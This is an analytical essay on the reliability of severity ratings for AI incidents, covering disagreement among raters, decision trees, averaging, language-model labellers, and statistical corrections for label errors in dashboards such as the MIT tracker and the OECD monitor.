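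Jafari and colleagues object that averaging experts' ratings can produce a score that no expert believes. If one psychiatrist rates a reply 4 because it refers the user to a doctor, and another rates it 2 because it never says it's an AI, the average of 3 reflects neither standard. Adding raters wouldn't solve this, because the average would depend on how many raters with each standard the researchers recruited. They also doubt that discussion would help, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a reasonable view and the group might only learn to conform. They consider how to combine ratings a policy choice, since it decides which mistakes the system makes and who suffers from them.

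It is hard to tell whether raters disagree because they hold different views without knowing whether each person would give the same ratings again. The CVSS users who rescored flaws after nine months changed the severity band 43% of the time, so a lot of the disagreement between people could be individual inconsistency. Because Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists rated each reply only once, the study can't separate a lasting difference in outlook from a passing one. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to tell sincere disagreement from noise. They removed raters who gave all 350 conversations the same label, which would also have removed anyone who sincerely thought every conversation was safe.

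Consistency alone doesn't show that a disagreement is principled. The psychiatrist who gave 332 replies a 2 is a convincing case of principled disagreement mainly because the researchers asked for the reason and it was a good one. They have no comparable explanation for most of the variation in severity ratings.

Some of the disagreement also comes from missing facts. One psychiatrist pointed out that raters have to imagine who is receiving the reply, and may imagine different people. An incident report describes a real victim, so a rater can sometimes find out what happened next. When someone can check a fact, such as how many people a crash killed, there is no point in keeping a range of opinions about it.

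Whether disagreement between raters is a problem depends on the purpose of the rating. Mishra and colleagues distinguish between trained raters, who apply a rule about what is unsafe, and crowd raters, who report how harmful something seems to them. If raters are judging whether an incident meets a written definition, disagreement comes from a fault in the rater, the definition or the evidence, and it makes sense to reduce it. But when a study asks how harmful people find an image, the spread of answers is the result. The severity scales for AI incidents mix the two kinds of question. Raters apply a rule when they count deaths, but must use their own standard to decide whether discrimination is "clear" or "widespread".

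### What a single published score can carry

If disagreement between raters is error, a database can publish one severity score per incident, as long as it also publishes the scoring rule and how reliably raters apply it. Readers would then know that a 3 might easily have been a 2. The rule would still favour somebody's values, as Bentley and colleagues' rubric does on whether a chatbot must say that it's an AI, but anyone could read the rule and object to it.

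The other view is that the database should publish the spread of ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 2 have the same average as 1, 1 and 4, but in the second set one rater saw severe harm where the others saw almost none. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start, keeping their ratings separate, and sending the most disputed cases for closer human review. That would be expensive for a database with thousands of incidents. It would also achieve little with two raters, because two ratings can't show whether a dissenting view is common or belongs to one person.

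A database could publish one figure each for deaths, money and the number of people affected, and correct it when better evidence appears. For rights, democratic norms and psychological harm, it could show each rater's level with a short reason. The extortion case would then appear as a loss of about $5,000, with one rater at level 2 for malicious content and another at level 3 because the gang had targeted a particular person. The MIT initiative could already do this for its ten pilot incidents, since both reviewers rated every type of harm before they discussed their answers.

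## Tested ways to make labels more consistent

Publishing each rater's answers makes disagreement visible but does not reduce it. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce it, but they often report only the agreement measured after the change, without an earlier figure or a comparison group.

### Clearer definitions and split questions

Raters agree most when a label is defined by something they can see. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two people coded 100 replies from AI models to users who had disagreed with them. The same two coders agreed much more on whether a reply contained an explicit apology (kappa 0.91) than on which of four things had happened to the model's original claim (kappa 0.54).

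This is a reason to replace words like "widespread" in a severity scale with things that a news report would mention. But careful drafting doesn't guarantee agreement. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* found only fair reliability on the main criterion of a manual for reviewing medical reports, even though the manual had been tested and revised and the doctors using it had been trained.

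Neither study shows what worked examples contribute. To measure that, researchers would have to give two groups of raters the same definitions and add examples for only one group.

CVSS 4.0 splits some of the questions that people disagreed about. It divides Attack Complexity into two questions, one about defences that the attacker must get past and one about conditions that must already hold on the target. It replaces Scope with separate ratings of the damage to the flawed system and to other systems. It is unclear whether these changes have helped, because *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* covers only version 3.1 and everyone in *Beyond the Mandate* used version 4.0.

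Splitting a question in two can reduce agreement on the combined answer. Suppose two raters agree on the original question 80% of the time and on each of the two new questions 85% of the time. If their disagreements on the new questions are independent, they will give the same pair of answers only 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.85). To match the original 80%, they would have to agree on each new question about 89% of the time. The split would still show which half of the original question raters disagree about more.

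### Decision trees in place of scores

A decision tree replaces the calculated score with a few questions that lead to a recommended action. CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* reports a pilot of SSVC, the system of four priority labels described earlier. Six analysts working from the same information assessed nine vulnerabilities, once as the software's supplier and once as an organisation that uses it. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

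| What the analysts decided | Options | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone is exploiting the flaw | 3 | 0.81 |
| Technical impact | 2 | 0.68 |
| How exposed the system is | 3 | 0.48 |
| Value of the supplier's portfolio | 2 | 0.26 |
| Impact on the organisation's mission | 5 | 0.15 |
| Impact on safety | 5 | 0.12 |
| Result for suppliers | Whole path | 0.23 |
| Result for users | Whole path | 0.30 |

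The analysts agreed well on whether attackers were using the flaw, which is a matter of record, but poorly on the harm to safety or to the organisation's mission, which they had to imagine. The last two figures use a strict definition of agreement, so analysts who reached the same priority by different paths through the tree counted as disagreeing.

Other features of the pilot made agreement more likely. Five of the six analysts had written the tree, and CERT/CC calculated the kappas after a meeting at which analysts discussed their differences and could change their answers. CERT/CC then made about ten changes, including dropping the question about the supplier's portfolio, but didn't test agreement again.

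A tree also measures something different from a score. The NVD gave a flaw in a Medtronic insulin pump a CVSS score of 5.3 (medium) and a flaw in a company's treasury software 8.8 (high). The tree instead put the insulin pump in the more urgent group. Koscinski and colleagues found a kappa of about zero between CVSS and SSVC. An organisation that switches to a tree should therefore expect different priorities, even if its analysts agree perfectly.

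### Rater training

Training seems to work best for small teams that keep working together. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* describes three pharmacists who classified errors in children's prescriptions. They trained by classifying the same records and discussing where they disagreed. Before data collection began, their lowest kappa was 0.77 for the type of error and 0.76 for its severity. A year later the figures were 0.95 and 1.0.

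The study's description of the training includes no kappa from before it began, so the benefit of the initial sessions is unknown. A year of working together may also have contributed to the later rise in kappa. The most experienced pharmacist's answers served as the standard, so the others may simply have learned to predict them.

Results were much worse in a larger group. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (2012), Forster, Taljaard and colleagues gave 30 doctors standardised training, then asked them whether medical care had caused each of 319 bad outcomes. The median kappa between pairs of doctors was 0.26. One doctor blamed medical care in 7% of cases and another in 68%. Neither years since medical school nor previous experience reviewing cases explained the differences.

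Organisers often combine remedies. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, 67 experienced doctors received a day's training, written guidance, a structured form and someone to consult. Combining remedies is sensible, but it makes it impossible to tell which one helped. The doctors also discussed every death they considered at all avoidable with an expert reviewer. This check could catch deaths wrongly judged avoidable, but not avoidable deaths that the first doctor had missed.

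### Fuller incident descriptions

Better descriptions of a case should help when raters disagree about the facts. When CERT/CC informally tested its decision tree, people who disagreed about the result often did so because they understood the scenario differently. Mylius likewise traced some of the widest gaps between a language model's severity ratings and a person's to sparse or inconsistent reports.

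In the pilot, CERT/CC gave every analyst the same details about who used the software and how, but kappa for mission impact was still 0.15. CERT/CC blamed the analysts' differing background assumptions and added advice on gathering information. As described earlier, evidence from CVE records is mixed on whether longer descriptions help.

A shared summary can also lead raters to agree on something that isn't quite true. In Popchanovska and colleagues' study, a second language model checked 375 of the listed actions against the original articles and judged 86.7% of them faithful. Most of the rest had lost a qualification or an attribution, so an action that a company had only said it would take could appear as done. Two raters working from such a list would probably agree, but both would be overstating what the article reported.

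### Discussion and consensus labels

Raters who discuss their differences usually agree more afterward, but another group might settle on a different answer. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* cites studies in which separate groups of reviewers discussed the same scientific paper. Discussion increased agreement within each group, but agreement between the groups did not improve and often fell.

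For example, suppose 60% of qualified raters would put an incident in the EU AI Act's high-risk tier and 40% in the limited-risk tier. Two raters picked at random would agree 52% of the time. Suppose they then work in pairs, and whenever a pair disagrees, each person is equally likely to win the argument. Every pair reaches a consensus, but 60% of the pairs settle on "high" and 40% on "limited", so two pairs would still agree with each other only 52% of the time.

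Discussion raises agreement between pairs more when one person has noticed a fact that the other missed, because most pairs would then move towards the same answer. But a shared habit can also raise agreement without anyone learning more about the incident. If every pair settled its disputes by choosing the higher tier, 84% of pairs would choose "high" and two pairs would agree 73% of the time.

Discussion may change decisions less than it changes scores. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites evidence that reviewers' scores usually move closer together after discussion. Some studies estimate that discussion moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

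The best way to test consensus labels is to have a second pair of reviewers discuss the same incidents, then compare the two pairs' labels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative had only one pair for its pilot, so nobody knows how reliable its consensus labels are.

### Averaging several raters

Averaging improves reliability without anyone having to change their mind. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability of a single rater, r:

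reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the share of the variation in one rater's scores that comes from real differences between incidents. The rest, 1 − r, is error. Averaging k raters' scores keeps the variation from real differences and divides the variation from error by k.

The MIT reviewers' weighted kappa for severity was 0.31. If that is the reliability of one rater, five raters together would reach 0.69 (1.55/2.24), and nine would reach 0.80 (2.79/3.48). Because 0.31 comes from only ten incidents, the table also shows the results if the true figure were 0.10 or 0.50.

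| Raters averaged | If one rater's reliability is 0.10 | If it is 0.31 | If it is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The formula assumes that the raters are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. It also assumes that the levels of the scale are evenly spaced, because otherwise an average means little. Weighted kappa is only an approximate substitute for r.

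Averaging assumes that raters' errors are independent, which is the assumption most likely to fail with AI incidents. If nine raters read the same mistaken article, all nine will repeat the mistake and averaging won't remove it. Raters also differ in strictness. If the same nine people rate every incident, a strict rater raises all the averages equally, but if each incident has a different panel, some incidents will look worse only because their raters were stricter.

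Hospital researchers average severity scores from several judges. *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates* cites advice to use at least four judges and a reliability coefficient of 0.859 for a panel of five. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula to that coefficient gives about 0.55 for one judge, just under 0.80 for three and 0.83 for four. The study treats 0.8 as acceptable, so these estimates fit the advice.

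Labels from unordered categories can't be averaged, so raters have to vote. Forster and colleagues estimated how many votes it takes to be 95% sure that medical care caused a bad outcome. Two doctors are never enough, and three are enough only if all of them say yes. But in the same model, the probability is above 99% even when only 14 of 30 doctors say yes. This result depends on the assumptions that the doctors' errors are independent and that they miss real cases more often than they raise false alarms. There were no known correct answers to check it against.

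### Eight language models on ten incidents

Labeling incidents with a language model costs less than having nine experts do it. The MIT initiative tested eight models on its ten pilot incidents. One was Sonnet 4, which the initiative's tracker was using at the time. The initiative compared each model's labels with the consensus labels and used the agreement between the two reviewers as the baseline.

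Every model scored well above the baseline on cause. Several matched or beat it on severity and risk domain, and those that fell short on the subdomain missed by about one incident. The EU AI Act risk level was much harder to label. Four of the eight models had a negative weighted kappa, which means they agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. Of the errors on this label, 57% put the risk too low and 43% too high.

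Matching the baseline on severity is a modest achievement, both because 0.31 is low and because the comparison favours the models. The 0.31 compares one person with another, while each model was compared with a consensus, which should contain less random error. If the consensus behaved like the average of the two reviewers' ratings, a third reviewer as unreliable as they were would score about 0.38 against it, and a rater who made no errors would score about 0.69. A model could therefore beat the baseline and still be worse than a third reviewer.

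The same problem affects exact matches. If two reviewers agree on seven incidents out of ten and settle each of the other three by adopting one reviewer's answer, each reviewer will match the consensus on an average of 8.5 incidents. A model that matches it on seven equals the baseline of how often the reviewers agreed with each other, but does worse than the reviewers' average match with the consensus.

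Mylius's spot-check of April 2025 found that the severity ratings for about 20% of incidents were one or two levels away from a person's rating. The pilot at least supplied the human comparison that the spot-check lacked.

### Prompts revised on the same ten incidents

To improve the EU ratings, the initiative had one of the models, Opus 4.6, read the reasoning behind the models' answers, especially answers that disagreed with the consensus. Opus 4.6 proposed five clarifications to the instructions, which the initiative tested separately and then together. With the combined clarifications, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

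This is a reasonable way to improve instructions, but the result is weak evidence of how well they would work on other incidents. The clarifications were written to fix mistakes on these ten, so they may fit the peculiarities of these cases. Choosing the best of several versions also favours lucky ones. Suppose six sets of instructions would each give the right answer 60% of the time. If their results were independent, there would be about a 67% chance that at least one got eight or more out of ten right. In practice the results would be correlated, which would make the effect smaller but not remove it.

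A fresh test set avoids both problems, as long as nobody uses it to revise the instructions. It also needs to be larger. If a model labeled 80 of 100 new incidents correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would be about 71% to 87%, compared with 44% to 97% for eight out of ten. The initiative plans a larger study and says it will hold back some incidents that people have reviewed.

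A larger study with a separate test set suggests that EU risk levels will remain hard to label. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,285 incidents and kept a fifth of them for testing. Their models got the EU level right only 50% to 54% of the time. Training on the other incidents raised one model's accuracy from 51% to 54% but lowered another's from 53% to 51%. The same training raised accuracy on whether a person or an AI was responsible from about 65% to over 80%. These were different models from those in the MIT pilot, and the newest models may do better.

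### Repeatability and accuracy

The MIT initiative also measured how often each model gave the same label when it ran three times on the same incident. Average self-consistency varied by model, from 69% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Opus 4.6.

Without high self-consistency, labels could change whenever somebody reran the tracker. But a model that called every incident "high risk" would score 100% on self-consistency. In the pilot, Haiku 4.5 was the least self-consistent model overall, yet it was one of the three that most clearly beat the baseline on severity. Its severity ratings may have been more consistent than its labels overall, but the example shows why self-consistency and performance against the baseline need separate tests.

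Running a model several times and keeping the majority answer removes some random variation. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify each risk three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. The results matched 84% of 50 labels assigned by hand. In a larger check, GPT-4o matched 83% of the human-assigned labels in MIT's risk repository.

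Many of the mismatches involved overlapping categories. One risk was that someone would use an ideal system for a purpose its creators didn't intend. GPT-4o filed it under malicious actors and misuse, while the repository has it under AI system safety. Both labels are defensible, and running the same model again wouldn't show which one the taxonomy's authors meant. Nine runs of one model also don't count as nine raters in the Spearman-Brown formula, because the runs share the model's systematic errors, so their errors aren't independent.

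Having several models vote on a label helps only if they make different mistakes. In the *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, three models voted on how to label each incident. Human reviewers found that 93% of the labels were right in the two best categories but only 13% in the worst. That category covers attacks on the databases of numerical representations that language models search, and the models often put incidents there that belonged under data poisoning.

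### Models that agree with people more than people agree with each other

In the incident-response study by Popchanovska and colleagues, the model's labels matched each annotator's more closely than the two annotators' labels matched each other. Pooled kappa was 0.76 between the annotators, and 0.84 and 0.88 between the model and each of them. The annotators had not seen the model's labels, so they weren't copying them.

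The published totals imply that the model assigned 1,100 labels, of which one annotator also chose 941 and the other 1,059. At least 900 of the model's labels must therefore match both annotators' choices. The annotators agreed on only 931 labels, so the model found at least 96.7% of these, which is good evidence that it did the task well.

The task may have favoured the model, though. GPT-5-mini had written the lists of actions that everyone labelled, so it was classifying its own wording. The researchers had also revised the model's instructions until they themselves agreed with its answers, then gave the annotators the same instructions. So although the model applied those instructions to those lists about as well as a person could, it may not do as well with the original articles.

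Results were less encouraging for the coding of AI replies to users. Coders chose one of four answers to describe what had happened to the AI's original claim. The model's kappa with a person was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.54 between two people. But when both people agreed, the model gave the same answer only 44.9% of the time. This rose to 85.2% when the researchers reduced the four answers to whether the AI had kept or dropped its claim. The 0.52 comes from 320 replies and the other figures from a subset of 100, so they aren't perfectly comparable. Even so, the model missed distinctions that both people saw, and comparing the two kappas would not have revealed this.

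In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could pick out the incidents relevant to each of two questions. One was about injuries and damage involving self-driving cars, and the other was about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The model had to decide whether each incident involved the right subject and whether it involved the right kind of harm, and only an incident that met both conditions counted as a full match.

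| Label | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars: full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Self-driving cars: right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Self-driving cars: right kind of harm | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Chatbots: full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Chatbots: right subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots: right kind of harm | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The model did better than the people on the full match for both questions, but much worse at recognising harm involving self-driving cars. Only three people rated the self-driving car incidents and four rated the chatbot incidents, and the model ran once. One of the four agreed perfectly with the model on the chatbot matches, and the researchers suspect this was because that person had seen the model's labels. Without that person, the model's average agreement with the raters falls from 0.81 to about 0.75, which is still above the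 human figure.

Agreement between people is also weaker evidence that they label consistently if they have already seen a model's labels. The two experts who labelled each RiskNet incident had a kappa of 0.74, but both started from labels that a model had proposed. When neither changed the model's label, they counted as agreeing, even if they would have chosen different labels on their own.

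## How label errors change dashboard totals and trends

A labelling tool can match experts' labels on most incidents and still produce a badly wrong total, because its mistakes rarely cancel out when one category is much smaller than the other. This affects the two public dashboards that chart labels on AI incidents, the MIT AI Incident Tracker and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

### From labels to charts

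The MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident tracker charts the number or proportion of incidents in each year. The company Arcola AI runs the language-model pipeline that labels the incidents. Users can split the bars by any label, or keep only the incidents above a chosen severity. One ready-made view shows incidents that meet the EU AI Act's definition of high or unacceptable risk. Beside the chart, the initiative lists trends, such as a yearly rise between 2021 and 2025 in the proportion of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Below the chart, it warns that some labels probably still differ from what experts would agree on, but it gives no error rate for any label.

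According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses news articles, which a company called Event Registry groups by event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into "incidents", which involve actual harm, "hazards", which could plausibly lead to harm, and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. An event first labelled an incident therefore becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards. Another model adds a summary, a harm type and a severity level. The OECD warns users that it doesn't verify the news reports and that the monitor may contain errors.

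In October 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,579 entries. Two of them, dated a day apart, concerned flaws that AI systems had found in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. The monitor labels one entry a hazard because nobody had reported a breach, and the other an incident because websites went offline while their owners installed the fix. Both summaries mention the outages, but the monitor treats them as harm in only one entry. A chart of incidents would count the PHP flaws once, while a chart of incidents and hazards together would count them twice.

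Journalists use these labels too. In the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) wrote that reports of malicious actors using AI had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. Both statements depend on the MIT tool's labels. Booth quoted an editor at the AI Incident Database who attributed part of the overall rise in incidents to greater media scrutiny.

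### Overcounting a rare category

Suppose a database contains 1,500 incidents, of which 150 (10%) are severe. A tool correctly labels 80% of the severe incidents and 90% of the others.

| | Labelled severe | Labelled not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Not severe | 135 | 1,215 | 1,350 |
| Total | 255 | 1,245 | 1,500 |

The tool labels 89% of incidents correctly, but the dashboard shows 255 severe incidents when there were only 150, an overcount of 70%. The tool mislabels 10% of non-severe incidents and 20% of severe ones. Because non-severe incidents are nine times as common, it wrongly flags 135 of them as severe and misses only 30 severe ones. As a result, only 47% of the incidents it flags are severe.

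The direction of the bias depends on how common the category is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for language models that mark other models' answers. The table keeps the same two error rates and changes only the true share of severe incidents.

| True share of severe incidents | Share on the dashboard | Flagged incidents that are severe |
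|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 14% |
| 10% | 17% | 47% |
| 33% | 33% | 80% |
| 50% | 45% | 89% |

When a third of incidents are severe, the false alarms and missed cases happen to be equal, so the total is right even though a fifth of the flags are wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) has a real case of partial cancellation, in which a language model checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. The model made eight false positives and 16 false negatives, but these 24 mistakes shifted the measured rate by only four percentage points. A total that matches an expert's total is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels are right.

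This arithmetic assumes that each incident has a correct label. But for harm to rights or democratic norms, "truly severe" can only mean that a particular panel would rate the incident severe.

Rarity also makes it hard to pick incidents out of the news. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the classifier that the monitor used until November 2024. In a test, the classifier found 90% of the AI incidents, and 89% of the examples it flagged were incidents. But the test contained 245 incidents and only 94 other examples, so these figures imply about 27 false alarms among the 94. The developers had deliberately chosen difficult examples, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary news was presumably much lower. Even a low rate, though, can produce more false alarms than correct detections when incidents are rare. The current monitor finds around ten incidents or hazards in every 1,000 AI events.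 If ten in 1,000 were genuine, a classifier that found nine of them and had a false-alarm rate of 2% would also flag about 20 events that were neither.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate and gave a correction. It uses the test's sensitivity, which here is the share of severe incidents that the tool labels severe, and its specificity, the share of non-severe incidents that it labels not severe:

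true share = (dashboard share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the dashboard share is 255/1,500 = 0.17. The corrected share is (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.07/0.70 = 0.10, which recovers the 150 severe incidents.

The numerator subtracts the false-alarm rate. The denominator is the gap between how often the tool flags severe incidents (80%) and how often it flags the others (10%). If the tool flagged both equally often, the gap would be zero and the dashboard would contain no information about severity. The correction fixes only the total and doesn't identify which 135 of the 255 flagged incidents are false alarms.

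Experts have to label some of the same incidents to measure the tool's error rates. Suppose they check 20 and find that two are severe, and the tool labeled both correctly. Its sensitivity then appears to be 100%, and the corrected total depends on how many of the other 18 it wrongly labeled severe.

| False alarms among 18 incidents | Chance of this, if the true rate is 10% | Corrected number of severe incidents |
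|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 255 |
| 1 | 30% | 182 |
| 2 | 28% | 99 |
| 3 | 17% | 6 |
| 4 or more | 10% | Below zero |

Of these, 182 is the closest to the true figure of 150. One extra false alarm in the check lowers the corrected total by 70 to 90 severe incidents, and nearly one check in ten would give an impossible answer. The MIT pilot had even fewer incidents, only ten, so it can't be used to correct the tracker's severity counts.

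The formula sometimes gives impossible answers in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of the four corrected rates for one catalogue were below zero, and specificity for that catalogue was estimated from three labels. The formula also fails when a tool flags nothing, because it then gives zero or less at any specificity, as long as the tool does better than chance. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated checker reported no defects in a batch of conversations with an AI agent, but human reviewers confirmed 23.

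Even a respectable validation study can leave the corrected figure very uncertain. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) applied the correction to rapid HIV tests of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, of whom 5.3% tested positive. The corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so a conventional 95% interval would run from below zero to almost 10%. The specificity estimate came from 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected figure would have been 5.6% if none had, and negative if two had.

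The usual interval relies on a normal approximation that is known to perform poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. A better interval would describe the uncertainty more accurately, but reducing it would require more expert labels.

### The highest rating in any category

The MIT tracker rates each incident for 13 types of harm, and one of its ready-made charts uses the highest of the 13 ratings. Suppose an incident did no serious harm of any type, but the tool has a 3% chance of wrongly rating each type as severe. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is:

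1 − 0.97^13 = 33%

About a third of harmless incidents would therefore appear as severe. If all 1,350 non-severe incidents in the earlier example were harmless, about 440 would wrongly appear as severe, nearly three for every incident that really was severe.

The mistakes probably aren't independent, because a model that misreads an article may overrate several kinds of harm at once. The figure would be 3% if all 13 mistakes always occurred together and 39% if no two ever did. Expert ratings of every harm type on a sizable sample of incidents would show where the tracker's figure falls in this range.

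The overall false-alarm rate also depends on the number of categories. The same calculation gives 26% for MIT's earlier scale, which had ten types of harm. The three types added since then would raise the number of "severe" incidents even if the tool's error rate in each category stayed the same. Part of the increase would be real, because the old scale had no place for these harms. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 3% with 13 categories, the tool could give a false alarm in only about 0.23% of individual ratings.

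Sorting by the highest rating also brings mistakes to the top. The MIT AI Risk Initiative offers a view that lists incidents involving malicious actors, with the most severe first. An incident can reach the top because it was severe or because the model overrated one kind of harm. Readers will soon notice the difference if they open the reports, but not if they only count the entries.

### False trends

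If the tool's error rates stay the same from year to year, they make real changes in proportions look smaller. With the error rates in the example, if the true share of severe incidents doubled from 10% to 20%, the dashboard would show a rise from 17% to 24%.

Label errors distort counts more easily. Suppose the database has 1,500 incidents in one year and 4,500 in a later year, with 150 severe incidents in each. The dashboard's count of severe incidents would rise from 255 to 555, because the tool would wrongly flag some of the 3,000 additional non-severe incidents as severe.

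This kind of error can't explain the eightfold rise that Booth reported. If error rates are constant, the dashboard count grows by a factor between the growth of the whole database and the true growth of the category. Booth put the growth in all incidents at 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, or a little over twofold, and said that 2025 had passed the 2024 total within ten months. Unless the database grew very sharply in that last year, the true rise in reports of malicious use must have been at least eightfold. This calculation would fail if the model had become much more likely to label recent reports as malicious than older ones, for example because recent articles describe scams more explicitly.

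Changes in the error rates are more misleading. Suppose the true share of severe incidents stays at 10% for two years, but in the second year a new version of the labeling tool halves the false-alarm rate from 10% to 5%. The share on the dashboard drops from 17% to 12.5%, which could be mistaken for AI becoming safer. If an analyst corrects both years using the old error rates, the apparent drop is even larger, from 10% to 3.6%.

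Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that correcting one model's scores with another model's error rates can reverse a comparison between them. Two language models answered biology questions, and a third judged whether each answer was right. The judge accepted one model's right answers 38 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, but for the other model the gap was only nine points. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using error rates from one of them, a comparison favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. An analyst who applied error rates measured on 2022 incidents to incidents from 2026 could be misled in the same way.

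Both dashboards have changed their methods. The OECD replaced its older classifier with language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling earlier entries. In testing, the older classifier got the type of harm right only 57% of the time and the severity level 76% of the time. Until the relabelling is complete, any chart that spans November 2024 mixes the two methods.

An earlier version of the MIT tracker put 3% of incidents in the EU AI Act's unacceptable tier and 35% in its high-risk tier, compared with 5% and 26% on the version described at the start. The database grew between versions, so the shift may reflect different incidents, a change in labelling, or both, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone. MIT also once reported that the unacceptable share had risen every year since 2022 and reached 4% in 2025, but the tracker's current list of trends omits this. In a year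 with 400 incidents, 4% is 16 incidents, and a one-point change in the false-alarm rate would add or remove about four. The EU tier was also the label that language models did worst on in the pilot.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to relabel the whole archive with the model and instructions that did best in the pilot. This would remove any jump caused by switching tools halfway through, but a constant bias would remain. For example, a tool that reports 17% when the true figure is 10% would do so for every year. Error rates could still vary by year if older incidents have less press coverage.

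Relabelling also means that new totals can't be compared directly with published figures, including those in TIME. The initiative could fix this by keeping the old labels and showing how many incidents moved between each pair of categories. Readers could then see how much of a change in the totals came from the relabelling.

### Combining expert and machine labels

With a random sample of incidents that experts have labelled, researchers can estimate a total without working out sensitivity and specificity. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared it with the Rogan-Gladen correction. It takes the machine's share for the unchecked incidents and subtracts the machine's average error in the sample:

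estimate = machine share, unchecked incidents − (machine share − expert share, in the sample)

Suppose experts label 200 of the 1,500 incidents and find 20 severe ones, while the tool flags 34 of the same 200 as severe. The tool overstates the severe share by 14 in 200, or seven percentage points. It flags 17% of the other 1,300 incidents, so the corrected estimate of the severe share is 17% − 7% = 10%.

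A tuned version gives the machine labels less weight when they are poor:

estimate = expert share in the sample + weight × (machine share, unchecked incidents − machine share in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 leaves the machine out. In the example, the best weight is about 0.39. The table applies Chen and colleagues' large-sample formulas to the same 200 expert labels.

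| Method | 95% margin of error | Equivalent number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±6.8 points | ±102 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.9 points | ±74 |
| Expert labels only | ±4.2 points | ±62 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±3.6 points | ±53 |

With a tool this inaccurate, the experts' 200 labels alone give a better estimate than either of the simpler corrections. Even with the tuned correction, 1,300 machine labels help only as much as about 74 additional expert labels would. If the tool instead labelled 95% of severe incidents and 99% of the others correctly, the tuned margin would fall to about 2.1 points. Reaching that margin with expert labels alone would take about 770 of them.

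Lee, Zeng and colleagues emphasise that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid when the experts' sample contains a different proportion of severe incidents from the database, as long as the tool makes the same kinds of mistake in both. Researchers who deliberately include extra severe cases could therefore use it without reweighting their sample, whereas basic prediction-powered inference needs a random sample. For a dashboard that covers several years, the safest course is to have experts label a new random sample from each year, which avoids assuming that old error rates still apply.

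All these methods assume the experts' labels are correct. The two reviewers in the MIT pilot often disagreed on severity, so a second panel might produce a different "true" total. The margins in the table don't include that uncertainty.

### Uses that survive noisy labels

Label errors do the least harm when people use the labels to search for incidents. In the example, someone who reads the 255 flagged incidents, about a sixth of the database, will find 120 of the 150 severe ones. False alarms only waste some time, because the reader discards them. The 30 missed incidents matter only if the search is supposed to be complete.

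Large changes in common categories are also fairly reliable, provided the tool and its instructions stay the same. The MIT tracker attributes around half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voice or images, after a sharp increase since 2022. An error of a few percentage points would not change that rough share or hide the increase.

Rankings of companies are much less reliable. Suppose two companies each have 30 incidents, three of them severe. With the error rates in the example, about five of each company's incidents would be labelled severe on average. But labelling mistakes alone create a roughly 30% chance that one company would have at least three more incidents labelled severe than the other. A newspaper could easily report this gap as a difference in safety.

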